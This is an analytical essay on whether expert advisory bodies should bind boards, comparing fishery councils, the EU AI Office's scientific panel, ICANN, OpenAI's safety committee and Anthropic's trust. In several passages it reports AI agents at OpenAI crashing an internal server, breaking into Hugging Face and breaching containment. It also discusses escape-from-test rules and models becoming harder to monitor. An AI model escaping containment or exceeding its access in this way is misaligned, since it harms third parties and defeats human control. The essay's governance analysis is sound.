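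The Mid-Atlantic council has used its power to decide how much risk of overfishing to accept. Its original policy allowed at most a 40 percent chance for a typical stock. In 2019 it voted to allow 45 percent for a stock at its target size and up to 49 percent for a larger one. Fishers gained larger catches from healthy stocks, and the council stayed within the law. Whether this weakened the ceiling depends on how one sees its purpose. The council still couldn't set an arbitrary number for a particular fish in a particular year, and it had to choose the risk level openly, for many stocks at once.

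The scientists' judgments are just as open to dispute. A large independent count of red snapper in the Gulf, finished in 2021, found roughly three times as many fish as the previous assessment. The Gulf council's scientific committee raised its overfishing limit to 25.6 million pounds (about 11,600 tonnes) but recommended an acceptable catch of only 15.4 million pounds (about 7,000 tonnes). Anglers and some politicians thought this far too cautious. The committee had reasons to be careful with a new method, but a 40 percent buffer greatly affects people who fish, and the council could not overrule it.

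Councils have influence over the scientists, because the law lets each council appoint its own scientific committee. A council can't overrule its committee this year, but it can later seek members who are more likely to agree with it.

### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

No public authority has to follow expert advice on AI in the way a fishery council does. The European Union comes closest to having a formal procedure. Its AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Commission lists 60 experts on the panel, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for a model's provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence.

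The panel's strongest formal power is to issue a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the model's provider. A model can be presumed to meet these conditions based on the amount of computing used to train it.

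The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the expert panel issues alerts. Any member can start preparing an alert, but issuing it requires the votes of a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert. It must decide whether to use its powers, such as demanding information, evaluating the model or requesting measures from the provider, and must close the alert if it decides not to. If it acts, a rapporteur and two other experts from the panel advise the Commission on the measures.

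The two weeks start only on receipt of a complete alert. If the panel sends one on 1 March, a decision is due by 15 March. But if the office asks for more information on 14 March, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it, and the deadline moves. The regulation doesn't limit how often the office can ask, and it has no rule that treats silence as a decision when a deadline is missed.

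The AI Office must decide how to respond to an alert, but it can decide to do nothing. Under Article 90 (ai-act-law.eu), the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but doesn't have to. The implementing regulation doesn't require the office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert. This is odd, because the office must give reasons when it refuses a smaller request. A third of the panel, 20 of its 60 members, can back such a request, which asks the Commission to demand documents from a company. The energy secretary has a stronger duty to give advisers reasons than the AI Office has when it closes an alert.

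There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year from August 2025, before its full enforcement powers began. But the Commission didn't appoint the experts until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not have issued any for the first ten of those twelve months.

The office has meanwhile acted without waiting for an alert. It gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the panel contributed questions to requests the office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says these covered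 every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a report that the Commission also asked whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

Contributing questions informally may be more useful than issuing an alert, because a company has to answer the Commission and can be fined for misleading it. But the panel contributes questions when the office wants them. An alert would matter most if the experts saw a danger that the office preferred not to pursue. No such case is publicly known, though one might not become public, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but doesn't mention alerts.

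### Advice from the UN panel and to California

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appoints for three years. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and for shorter briefs when the panel thinks they are needed. The panel presents its report at a yearly meeting of governments and others, and its co-chairs can discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year, but no state has to respond.

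The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI controls what it publishes. Its first brief, in September 2026, dealt with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the finding that stopping this incident was no assurance that humans can reliably control such agents, and notes that the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's conclusions. Governments would probably have been much less willing to give that freedom to a panel with the power to bind them.

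California's recommendations of November 2026 have no binding force either, but they are far more prescriptive. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned them in September, and state agencies wrote them with advice from four outside experts. The plan is 85 pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). It proposes that the state set minimum safety standards and that licensed independent auditors test models against them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and that the state might assign auditors so that companies couldn't choose their own.

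The most forceful proposal would let state officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model at once. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and the order would apply while a court reviewed it. Auditors would have to give the state their unredacted findings, so a company couldn't hide a bad result from the regulator, but officials would decide whether to act on it. An auditor's finding would not bind them the way a scientific committee's figure binds a fishery council.

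All of this needs legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will soon succeed Newsom, who asked for the advice.

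## The rules compared on one recommendation

Suppose that on 1 March a board receives this advice from a committee of experts: "do not launch until this fault is fixed". The managers think the fault is tolerable and want to launch that month. At ICANN the launch might be a new domain ending, and at an AI company it would be a new model. Assume that the committee has kept within its remit and that all 16 voting seats on ICANN's board are filled.

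### Advice to ICANN's board

If the advice comes from the SSAC, the board owes it a reasoned answer but has no deadline, so the directors can approve the launch first and explain afterwards. They may still have to wait, because section 3.6 of ICANN's bylaws covers any policy that substantially affects third parties or the operation of the internet. ICANN must announce such a policy at least 21 days before the board acts and let people comment. If it announces the launch on 1 March, the earliest vote is on 22 March. That delay may help the SSAC more than the duty to respond does, because the public can read its warning before the directors vote.

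Section 2.1 requires a majority of *all* directors for such a policy, so the launch needs nine votes however many directors attend. If the advice is GAC consensus advice, the board needs ten votes to reject it at a full meeting, but nine or fewer if anyone is absent. For this kind of decision, the GAC rule therefore adds a vote only if every director attends. Governments gain more from the board's inaction, because the directors can't approve the launch without rejecting the advice.

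The bylaws are less clear about a launch the board approved before 1 March. The GAC's protection applies when the board "determines to take an action" contrary to its advice, and staff carrying out an old decision may not need a new one.

If the board does not respond, the SSAC could try asking for reconsideration, a procedure in which a committee of directors examines a complaint and the full board decides it. The directors would therefore be judging their own delay. Anyone materially affected by the board's inaction can use this procedure, but it is uncertain whether that includes a committee whose only complaint is that the board did not respond. The final decision is due within 135 days, so if the SSAC complained on 1 June, the deadline would be 14 October.

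Challenges to a resolution can follow a faster version of the procedure. The directors' committee makes its recommendation within about two weeks of ICANN posting the resolution, and the full board must then decide. The procedure does not stop the launch in the meantime.

### A halt at OpenAI and a warning at Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could issue the same sentence as an order or a request. If it is an order, the company must hold the model back until the committee agrees to release it, and managers gain nothing by not replying. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the committee's approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. How strong that right is therefore depends partly on what the committee did before October 2025, which the memorandum doesn't explain. If the committee only makes a request,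 the memorandum doesn't oblige the company to answer.

It is also unclear whether the nonprofit's full board could reverse the halt. Overruling a single decision might not count as a change in the committee's authority, so the nonprofit might not have to tell the attorney general.

The nonprofit could enforce its contract with the company, although most of its directors would then be suing a company they also direct. California's attorney general could go to court, but would first have to learn that the company had ignored the committee. The Delaware Department of Justice lists advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance among the commitments, but one disputed release probably isn't such a change.

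At Anthropic, the trustees' recommendation would be advisory. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on a model's risks. The trust's consent matters only for a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk. So managers don't need the trust's consent if they argue that the fault is harmless, but they probably do if they argue that it is no worse than the faults in rival models.

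Press accounts disagree about how far the trust's power goes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but doesn't explain how. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds that the prospectus gives the trust power only through board seats. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, could not recall any explicit rule that sends release decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). NDTV Profit's narrower reading fits the published rules better, except that the trust sometimes has the right to approve Risk Reports.

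The trustees could still try to change the board. The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, but only three alone. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth, and the founders will probably control that committee. Sharma also mentions extra approval requirements for one seat. The trustees could therefore replace three directors over the fault without anyone's agreement, one short of a majority.

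The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share can enforce the trust agreement. Other investors can do so only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year. They must also keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Someone who first bought shares when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 can't qualify before November 2027. A successful lawsuit would protect only the trust's own rights, which don't include a general right to have faults fixed before a launch.

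California might also act if Anthropic skipped an approval that its published safety framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the state's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. But the group could only complain, and it was up to the state to decide whether to investigate.

### A panel like Meta's and a ceiling like the fisheries rule

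Under Meta's rules, advice about a launch would be a policy recommendation. The company would have to answer publicly within 60 days, by 30 April, but it could launch in March. If it had agreed to treat the advice like a decision about a post, it would have to comply by 8 March.

It isn't clear who could force Meta to comply with individual content decisions. In a trust agreement amendment published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta commits that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them. That is weaker than the charter's requirement to carry them out, and neither phrase identifies anyone who could sue.

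The fisheries rule limits a quantity, so it fits a launch awkwardly. The closest equivalent would be a law against launching anything riskier than the board's scientists allow. The launch would be unlawful from 1 March whether or not the board replied, and a unanimous vote wouldn't change that. The directors could adopt a more lenient policy on acceptable risk, as fishery councils do, but it would have to cover launches in general.

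### The answers side by side

A question mark shows that public documents don't settle the answer.

| Rule | Last date for an answer | If no answer comes | Needed to launch with the fault | Who learns of a refusal | Who can enforce the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAC advice | None, only "timely" | The board can still approve the launch | Nine of 16 directors | The SSAC and the public | Anyone the breach harms, perhaps the SSAC (?) |
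| GAC consensus advice | None | The launch waits, unless the board had already approved it (?) | Ten of 16 directors, then talks with governments | Governments and the public | Anyone the breach harms, perhaps the GAC (?) |
| OpenAI's committee, if it orders a halt | None published (?) | The halt continues | The committee's consent, by an unknown number of votes (?) | Perhaps nobody outside OpenAI (?) | The nonprofit and California's attorney general |
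| Anthropic's trust | None published (?) | Managers can probably launch (?) | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the trust | The trust, presumably (?) | Trustees, the company, founders and large investors for the trust agreement; perhaps California for the scaling policy (?) |
| Panel like Meta's, giving policy advice | 30 April | The company can still launch | The company's own decision | The public | Perhaps nobody (?) |
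| Fisheries rule | None needed | The launch stays unlawful | A new finding from the scientists | Nobody, since the board can't lawfully refuse | A court, if someone sues |

The table leaves out one likely dispute, in which the engineers report on 20 March that they have fixed the fault and the advisers disagree. Under the fisheries rule the scientists would decide whether the fault was fixed, and under OpenAI's approval right the committee presumably would. At ICANN the board would decide whether it had met the SSAC's condition.

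Nine directors could likewise declare the fault fixed and approve the launch as consistent with the GAC's advice, which would avoid the ten-vote rule. Governments would object, but the bylaws don't specify who decides whether an action is consistent with their advice. A recommendation that included a test for the repair would be harder to get around.

### Publicity, power and expertise

At ICANN, outsiders can usually see both the advice and the board's answer. For a policy decision, the minutes must include the board's reasons and each director's vote. Outside a few categories such as personnel and legal matters, the directors can keep a resolution secret only by a three-quarters vote. If all 16 vote, that requires twelve directors, more than are needed to reject governments' advice. But someone following the SSAC's advice wouldn't know when to expect a decision. Of the six rules, only the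 one based on Meta's panel sets a date in advance, and that date doesn't delay the launch.

OpenAI's committee has far more power over a launch than the SSAC, but outsiders can't see how it uses that power. Seven of the table's eleven question marks are in the two AI companies' rows. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public". OpenAI's committee has delayed models, and secrecy doesn't prove that its veto is weak. But outsiders might never learn that the committee had objected, whereas if ICANN's board ignored a warning, the SSAC could point to its published advice and the missing answer.

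Advisers with more technical knowledge don't consistently get more protection against having their advice rejected. ICANN's board can reject the SSAC's advice more easily than the GAC's. Anthropic's trustees include the physicist Christopher Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. These trustees have power over the board but aren't specialists in testing AI models. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of the chief executive of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

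Experts can have strong powers too, as OpenAI's committee and the fishery scientists do. The rules may differ more because of who had leverage when they were written. Governments could threaten ICANN's role, two attorneys general could challenge OpenAI's restructuring, and Congress could legislate for the fishery councils. The SSAC had no comparable leverage. Leverage doesn't explain every case, since Meta and Anthropic both set up their outside bodies voluntarily.

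### Where ICANN and AI companies differ

ICANN's technical advisers are mostly outsiders, and its bylaws allow them expenses but no pay for serving on a committee. OpenAI's committee consists of directors, who owe legal duties to the nonprofit, so giving it a veto moves a decision from one group of directors to another. Giving the SSAC a veto would be a much bigger step, because it would move the decision to people who don't owe ICANN a director's duties. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a closer match for the SSAC because the chief executive can reject its advice, although the group's members work for the company and most SSAC members don't work for ICANN.

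The cost of waiting differs too. ICANN has no shareholders expecting a return, whereas the AI company Sharma imagines has already promised a model to customers and reserved the computing power to run it, so a delay would mean missing a revenue target. ICANN's board has often followed the SSAC's advice without being bound to, but that is weak evidence that a company's managers would do the same when a launch was worth billions of dollars.

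AI companies also make some decisions much faster than ICANN, where a naming policy can take years and a delay of a few months may do little harm. At OpenAI, AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026, and Not For Private Gain reports that the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents then broke into Hugging Face. Even ICANN's urgent procedure would have been too slow to stop the evaluations, as would a 60-day deadline like Meta's.

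Restarting a test is also not a launch, so most of the rules in the table would not have covered the decision that mattered in July if they applied only to launches. OpenAI's approval right might have covered it if the unpublished contract extends that right to testing, but the committee would have needed to learn about the server within three days.

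## Should technical advice bind the board?

The case for binding advice rests on three claims: the committee judges the technical question better than the board, the board's interests distort its judgement, and a promise to follow advice means little if the board can drop it under pressure. If directors judged the question as well as their advisers, or had no reason to ignore the advice, a duty to respond to it would probably be enough.

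### Are the advisers better judges?

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) defines an expert as someone who judges a subject more reliably than others do. This gives a simple argument for obedience. If a committee spots dangerous faults more reliably than the directors do, the directors will make fewer mistakes by following it than by following their own opinions, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

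Knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and points out that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. A board can also consent, within the limits of company law, by adopting a rule or signing a contract. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can usually withdraw consent before the operation, while binding advice is meant to stop the board from withdrawing.

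Viehoff argues that obeying an expert helps only if one can recognise the expert's guidance more reliably than one can answer the question oneself. He thinks citizens of a pluralistic country normally can't do this well enough to justify rule by experts. A board has an easier task because it needs advisers on only one subject, but the relevant expertise in AI is hard to judge. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led AI project, warns against treating a record of machine-learning publications as proof that someone can assess catastrophic risks. It cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts in the study of those risks.

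The board can partly solve this by testing its advisers on questions with checkable answers. For example, a panel might predict whether a model can break into a practice network, and testers could check within days. A good record on such predictions is decent evidence that the panel's next one will be right. It is much weaker evidence that the panel can predict whether a model will cause a catastrophe, because nobody has a long record of predicting those.

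Economists have studied when someone in charge should hand a decision to a better-informed person instead of asking for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that handing over the decision is better unless the two people's interests conflict too much relative to how uncertain the person in charge is. This supports giving power to advisers who broadly share the board's aims. But the model measures success by what is good for the person in charge, whereas the main worry about an AI company is harm to outsiders. A board could benefit from keeping a decision whose worst effects fall on other people.

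### Does the board's interest distort its judgement?

Some of the best evidence on overruling advice comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. When managers faced similar applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. They often overruled the test out of bias or error, not only because they knew something it had missed.

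This evidence is useful but indirect. The managers made many small decisions about jobs the test was designed for, whereas releasing a new AI model is a rare decision with no equally reliable test. The study also can't show how much a financial interest, rather than ordinary overconfidence, would distort a director's judgement.

Advisers have interests too. A safety committee may get the blame for approving a disaster but little credit for a successful launch, so members who protect their reputations would delay too often. However, a company can correct its advisers' incentives more easily than its directors'. It can bar advisers from owning its shares and pay them the same whatever they recommend, but it needs directors who care whether the business survives. In most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over releases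 without enough challenge from the board.

### Do promises survive pressure?

According to GovAI, Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But such a promise is supposed to withstand competitive pressure. Anthropic can also change its policy quickly. It put four versions into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, though some changes may have been minor.

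Anthropic argues that circumstances had changed. It says its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. If less careful rivals kept going, a pause by one company might do little for safety. So some promises deserve to be dropped, and a rule making this one permanent could have done harm. But Anthropic also credits the old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, so the promise seems to have been useful.

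A promise can also carry a penalty for breaking it rather than be unbreakable. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* analyses a government that appoints a central banker who is tougher on inflation than the government itself, but can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty protects the banker in ordinary times. In an extreme crisis the government would be willing to accept it, so the banker gives way. An advisory committee could have similar protection if the board faced a real penalty for overriding it.

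### An example with numbers

Suppose that 10 percent of new models are hazardous. An expert panel examines every model and flags 80 percent of the hazardous ones, but also 20 percent of the safe ones. Releasing a hazardous model causes 100 units of harm, and delaying a safe one causes 5. For simplicity, assume that delaying a hazardous model causes no harm and gives engineers time to fix it.

Out of 100 models, ten are hazardous and the panel flags eight of them. It also flags 18 of the 90 safe ones. Only eight of its 26 flags are therefore correct, so a flagged model has about a 31 percent chance of being hazardous:

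8 ÷ (8 + 18) ≈ 0.308

The board should follow the panel's warnings even though most are false alarms. Releasing a flagged model has an expected loss of 0.308 × 100 = 30.8, while delaying it has an expected loss of 0.692 × 5 ≈ 3.5.

If a board counts only a tenth of the harm because the rest falls on outsiders, it weighs a harm of 3.1 against a loss of 3.5 from delay and releases the model. Binding advice would force the company to delay, which saves about 27 for each flagged model. But binding advice matters here only if the board severely undercounts the harm, because a board that counted more than about 11 percent of it would delay voluntarily.

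Now suppose that a needless delay costs 50, perhaps because the new model fixes a security fault in the one already on sale. Delaying a flagged model then costs 34.6 on average, more than the 30.8 from releasing it. Binding advice does harm in this case because it stops the board from releasing the model, which is the better choice even though the board makes it out of bias.

| Cost of a needless delay | Average cost of delaying a flagged model | Average cost of releasing it | The biased board's choice | Effect of binding advice |
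|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 30.8 | Delay | None |
| 5 | 3.5 | 30.8 | Release | Helps |
| 20 | 13.8 | 30.8 | Release | Helps |
| 50 | 34.6 | 30.8 | Release | Harms |

With these figures, binding advice helps when the loss from a needless delay is between about 4.4 and 44.4. That range is wide, but the panel may not know whether a particular launch falls within it, since managers usually know more about the loss a delay would cause. *Accept or Reject*, a theoretical study of decisions such as whether to approve a loan, found that when the person in charge also has private information, non-binding advice works better than delegation or a rule requiring everyone's consent. This is a good argument against binding advice when the board honestly weighs the harm, but a much weaker one when the board ignores nine tenths of it.

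### Is the technical question purely technical?

A decision to release a model depends on how much risk people should bear for its benefits, and knowing how models work doesn't settle that. Values also affect the panel's technical finding. According to the argument from "inductive risk", which *Inductive Risk* traces to the philosopher Richard Rudner in 1953, evidence never completely proves a scientific claim, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and their answer should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In the example, the panel could catch more than 80 percent of hazards by flagging models on weaker evidence, but it would also delay more safe ones, so it has to weigh the harm from missed hazards against the harm from delays.

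The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need only assign probabilities and can leave it to others to act on them. A panel could likewise report a 31 percent chance of hazard instead of telling the board to delay. The board would then apply a limit it had set in advance, much as fishery councils choose an acceptable risk before their scientists calculate the catch ceiling.

This works best where the evidence supports a reasonably precise probability, which in AI it often doesn't. Anthropic's models, for example, passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Experts who had to turn such evidence into one number would also be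 judging how cautious to be.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which urged agencies to keep risk assessment conceptually distinct from decisions about managing the risk. The report didn't recommend giving the two jobs to entirely separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. The paper's 2025 proposal goes further and would create a team that only estimates risk. This would make hidden value judgements easier to spot but wouldn't remove them.

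### Who answers for the decision?

Directors have legal duties to the organisation, and its owners or members can usually replace them. Outside advisers ordinarily face neither constraint, so binding advice can give power to people who are not accountable for how they use it. After a bad decision, the board could blame the committee, and the committee could reply that it had only answered a technical question. In the .amazon case, an independent panel expected ICANN's board to judge the governments' objections for itself.

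However, directors often don't answer to the people their decisions can harm. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital, the patients can't vote the directors out, and the shareholders who can may have profited from the release. Defenders of the board can reply that regulation or liability should make directors answer to the public before any power goes to advisers, who don't answer to the public either. Until that happens, a committee with binding power needs duties of its own, which might include publishing its reasons and facing outside review of its mistakes. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the ethics boards of several companies, although that organisation would need oversight too.

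### Capture, packing and an empty committee

The more force advice has, the more an organisation gains by controlling the advisers. A recent American example is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Commonwealth Fund's *New Federal Vaccine Recommendations Introduce Ambiguity and Could Lead to Coverage Headaches* explains that federal law requires most private health plans to cover the committee's recommended vaccines at no charge to patients.

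The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced all 17 members of a vaccine advisory committee. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Kennedy had broken the law requiring balanced advisory committees, and blocked 13 appointees. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reported on 6 October that the committee hadn't met since. The administration argued that the order left too few members for a valid meeting. Some of the appeal judges doubted that the first judge had justified blocking the appointees.

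Officials had also changed vaccine policy directly. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) lists a May 2025 directive and a January 2026 CDC memo among the actions that medical groups challenged in court. A rule protecting the committee's members wouldn't have been enough if officials could change the recommendations without them.

An empty committee can do harm as well. In August 2026 regulators approved a new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but the committee couldn't recommend it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a patient with asthma who had to pay $40 for the vaccine because the insurer said it lacked a recommendation. If a recommendation arrives in January 2027 instead of December 2026, many plans might not have to cover the vaccine until January 2029, a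 year later. A company that needed a panel's approval for every release would be in a similar position if the panel had too few members to vote.

An organisation can also capture a purely advisory committee, so the risk of capture isn't a decisive objection to binding advice. But advisers need better protection once their advice binds. Yoshino and Lemos propose fixed, staggered terms and letting the committee choose its own members. If one of five members left each year, an organisation would need three years to change the majority, even if it chose every replacement. However, a committee that chooses its own members can keep repeating its mistakes.

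### Would advisers soften their advice?

Experts who know that a warning will automatically cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars may hesitate to give one. Suppose the panel in the example becomes more reluctant, so that it flags only 50 percent of hazardous models and 5 percent of safe ones. With a needless delay costing 5 again, the total cost over 100 models is:

- 290 if the panel is candid and the board follows it;
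- about 523 if the advice binds and the panel softens it;
- 1,000 if the panel is candid and the board ignores it.

Binding the biased board is still worthwhile here, but binding a board that already listens would make things worse.

Binding authority could instead make advisers speak more plainly, since those who expect the board to discount their warnings have a reason to exaggerate. It may also change what they investigate. In the model in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who gets to decide learns which action suits the expert best and takes it. An expert who has to persuade a decision-maker may have reason to gather information that is equally useful to both. A safety panel that has to persuade the board might therefore find out whether a smaller fix would do instead of stopping the release.

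### Binding only on a defined finding

A board could agree in advance that certain findings will bind it. For example, it might have to withhold any model that escapes from a test environment in more than one of 50 attempts. The board would still decide how much risk is acceptable, but the rule would rely on experts' better judgment of technical questions and guard against the board breaking its promises under pressure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a stronger version, in which technical experts would approve large training runs and some internal uses of models but, as far as possible, rule only on technical safety. The paper acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between safety and strategy, because worries about competitors can affect how much risk experts tolerate.

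Managers can most easily evade such a rule by narrowing the question they ask the panel. They might ask whether a model can escape from a computer with no internet connection, even though customers will use it online. The panel could truthfully answer no, and the rule wouldn't apply. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an economic distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A panel that can't choose its own tests has much less real authority than its rules suggest. Schuett and colleagues warn that managers can also bury an important result in a long document. The panel therefore needs control over its questions and access to the model. Even then, a fixed list of findings will miss dangers that nobody thought to include.

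### Binding only towards caution

Another rule lets the committee stop a release but never require one. The argument for this rule assumes that the board's interests push it towards releasing too early. The rule can't help if the board is too cautious. OpenAI's committee has this kind of power, and the company accepted both of the delays that the committee is known to have formally requested.

A mistaken halt can still be expensive, as the example showed, and waiting isn't always the cautious choice. If an older model has a serious security flaw and the new one fixes it, a halt leaves customers exposed. The committee would then need to compare the two models instead of judging the new one alone.

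Companies can evade the rule by calling a release something else. A "limited preview" for 10,000 customers may carry much of the risk of a full launch, and a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it. A better definition of "release" would include giving anyone access to the model, including the company's own staff and AI agents. Managers might also split one large upgrade into a dozen small ones, each too minor to need a review.

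### A halt that lapses

A committee might have the power to stop a release for 30 days, after which the halt ends unless the committee renews it. This rule allows for both the chance that experts notice a danger before the board does and the risk that they are wrong. If a needless delay causes a loss of 5 a month in the example, a halt would have to last almost nine months before it caused a greater loss on average than releasing the flagged model. A 30-day halt is therefore worth the small expected loss, provided that engineers use the time to find and fix the fault, since a halt without a fix only postpones the harm.

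Managers can defeat the rule by responding slowly to the committee. If the committee asks for test results on the second day and receives them on the twenty-ninth, it will have to renew the halt without having learned anything or let the release go ahead. The time limit should therefore pause while the committee waits for information it has requested from the company. The committee could also abuse the rule by renewing every halt automatically. One answer is to require three of five votes to start a halt and four to extend it.

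*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests the opposite default, under which restarting a model's training after a pause might need a supermajority. This is safer if the pause was justified but causes more needless delay if it wasn't. A halt that lapses by default suits a weak early warning, while requiring a supermajority to restart makes more sense after a serious incident.

### Overriding advice with published reasons

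Finally, the advice could bind unless, say, two thirds of the directors vote to override it and publish their reasons before the release. This rule takes account of the claims about expertise and distorted interests, but it lets directors respond to facts outside the committee's remit and keeps them answerable for the outcome. In Dessein's model, someone who delegates a decision but keeps a veto usually does worse than someone who delegates it fully, unless the two sides' interests conflict severely. This result counts against making overrides easy, although success is again measured by the interests of the person in charge.

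Requiring a supermajority to override the committee protects it only if directors disagree with one another. If every director counts only a tenth of the harm, they will all vote to override. The requirement works better when somebody without a financial interest in the company chooses more than a third of the directors, because those directors could block an override.

Even a unanimous board must publish its reasons for overriding the committee, but it can make them vague or withhold them on security grounds. It can also claim that engineers have fixed the fault, so it isn't overriding anything. To prevent this, the rule could require the committee to confirm the repair, and an outside reviewer with the necessary clearance could read any reasons too dangerous to publish. A board that expected unwelcome advice could still replace the advisers before they gave it.
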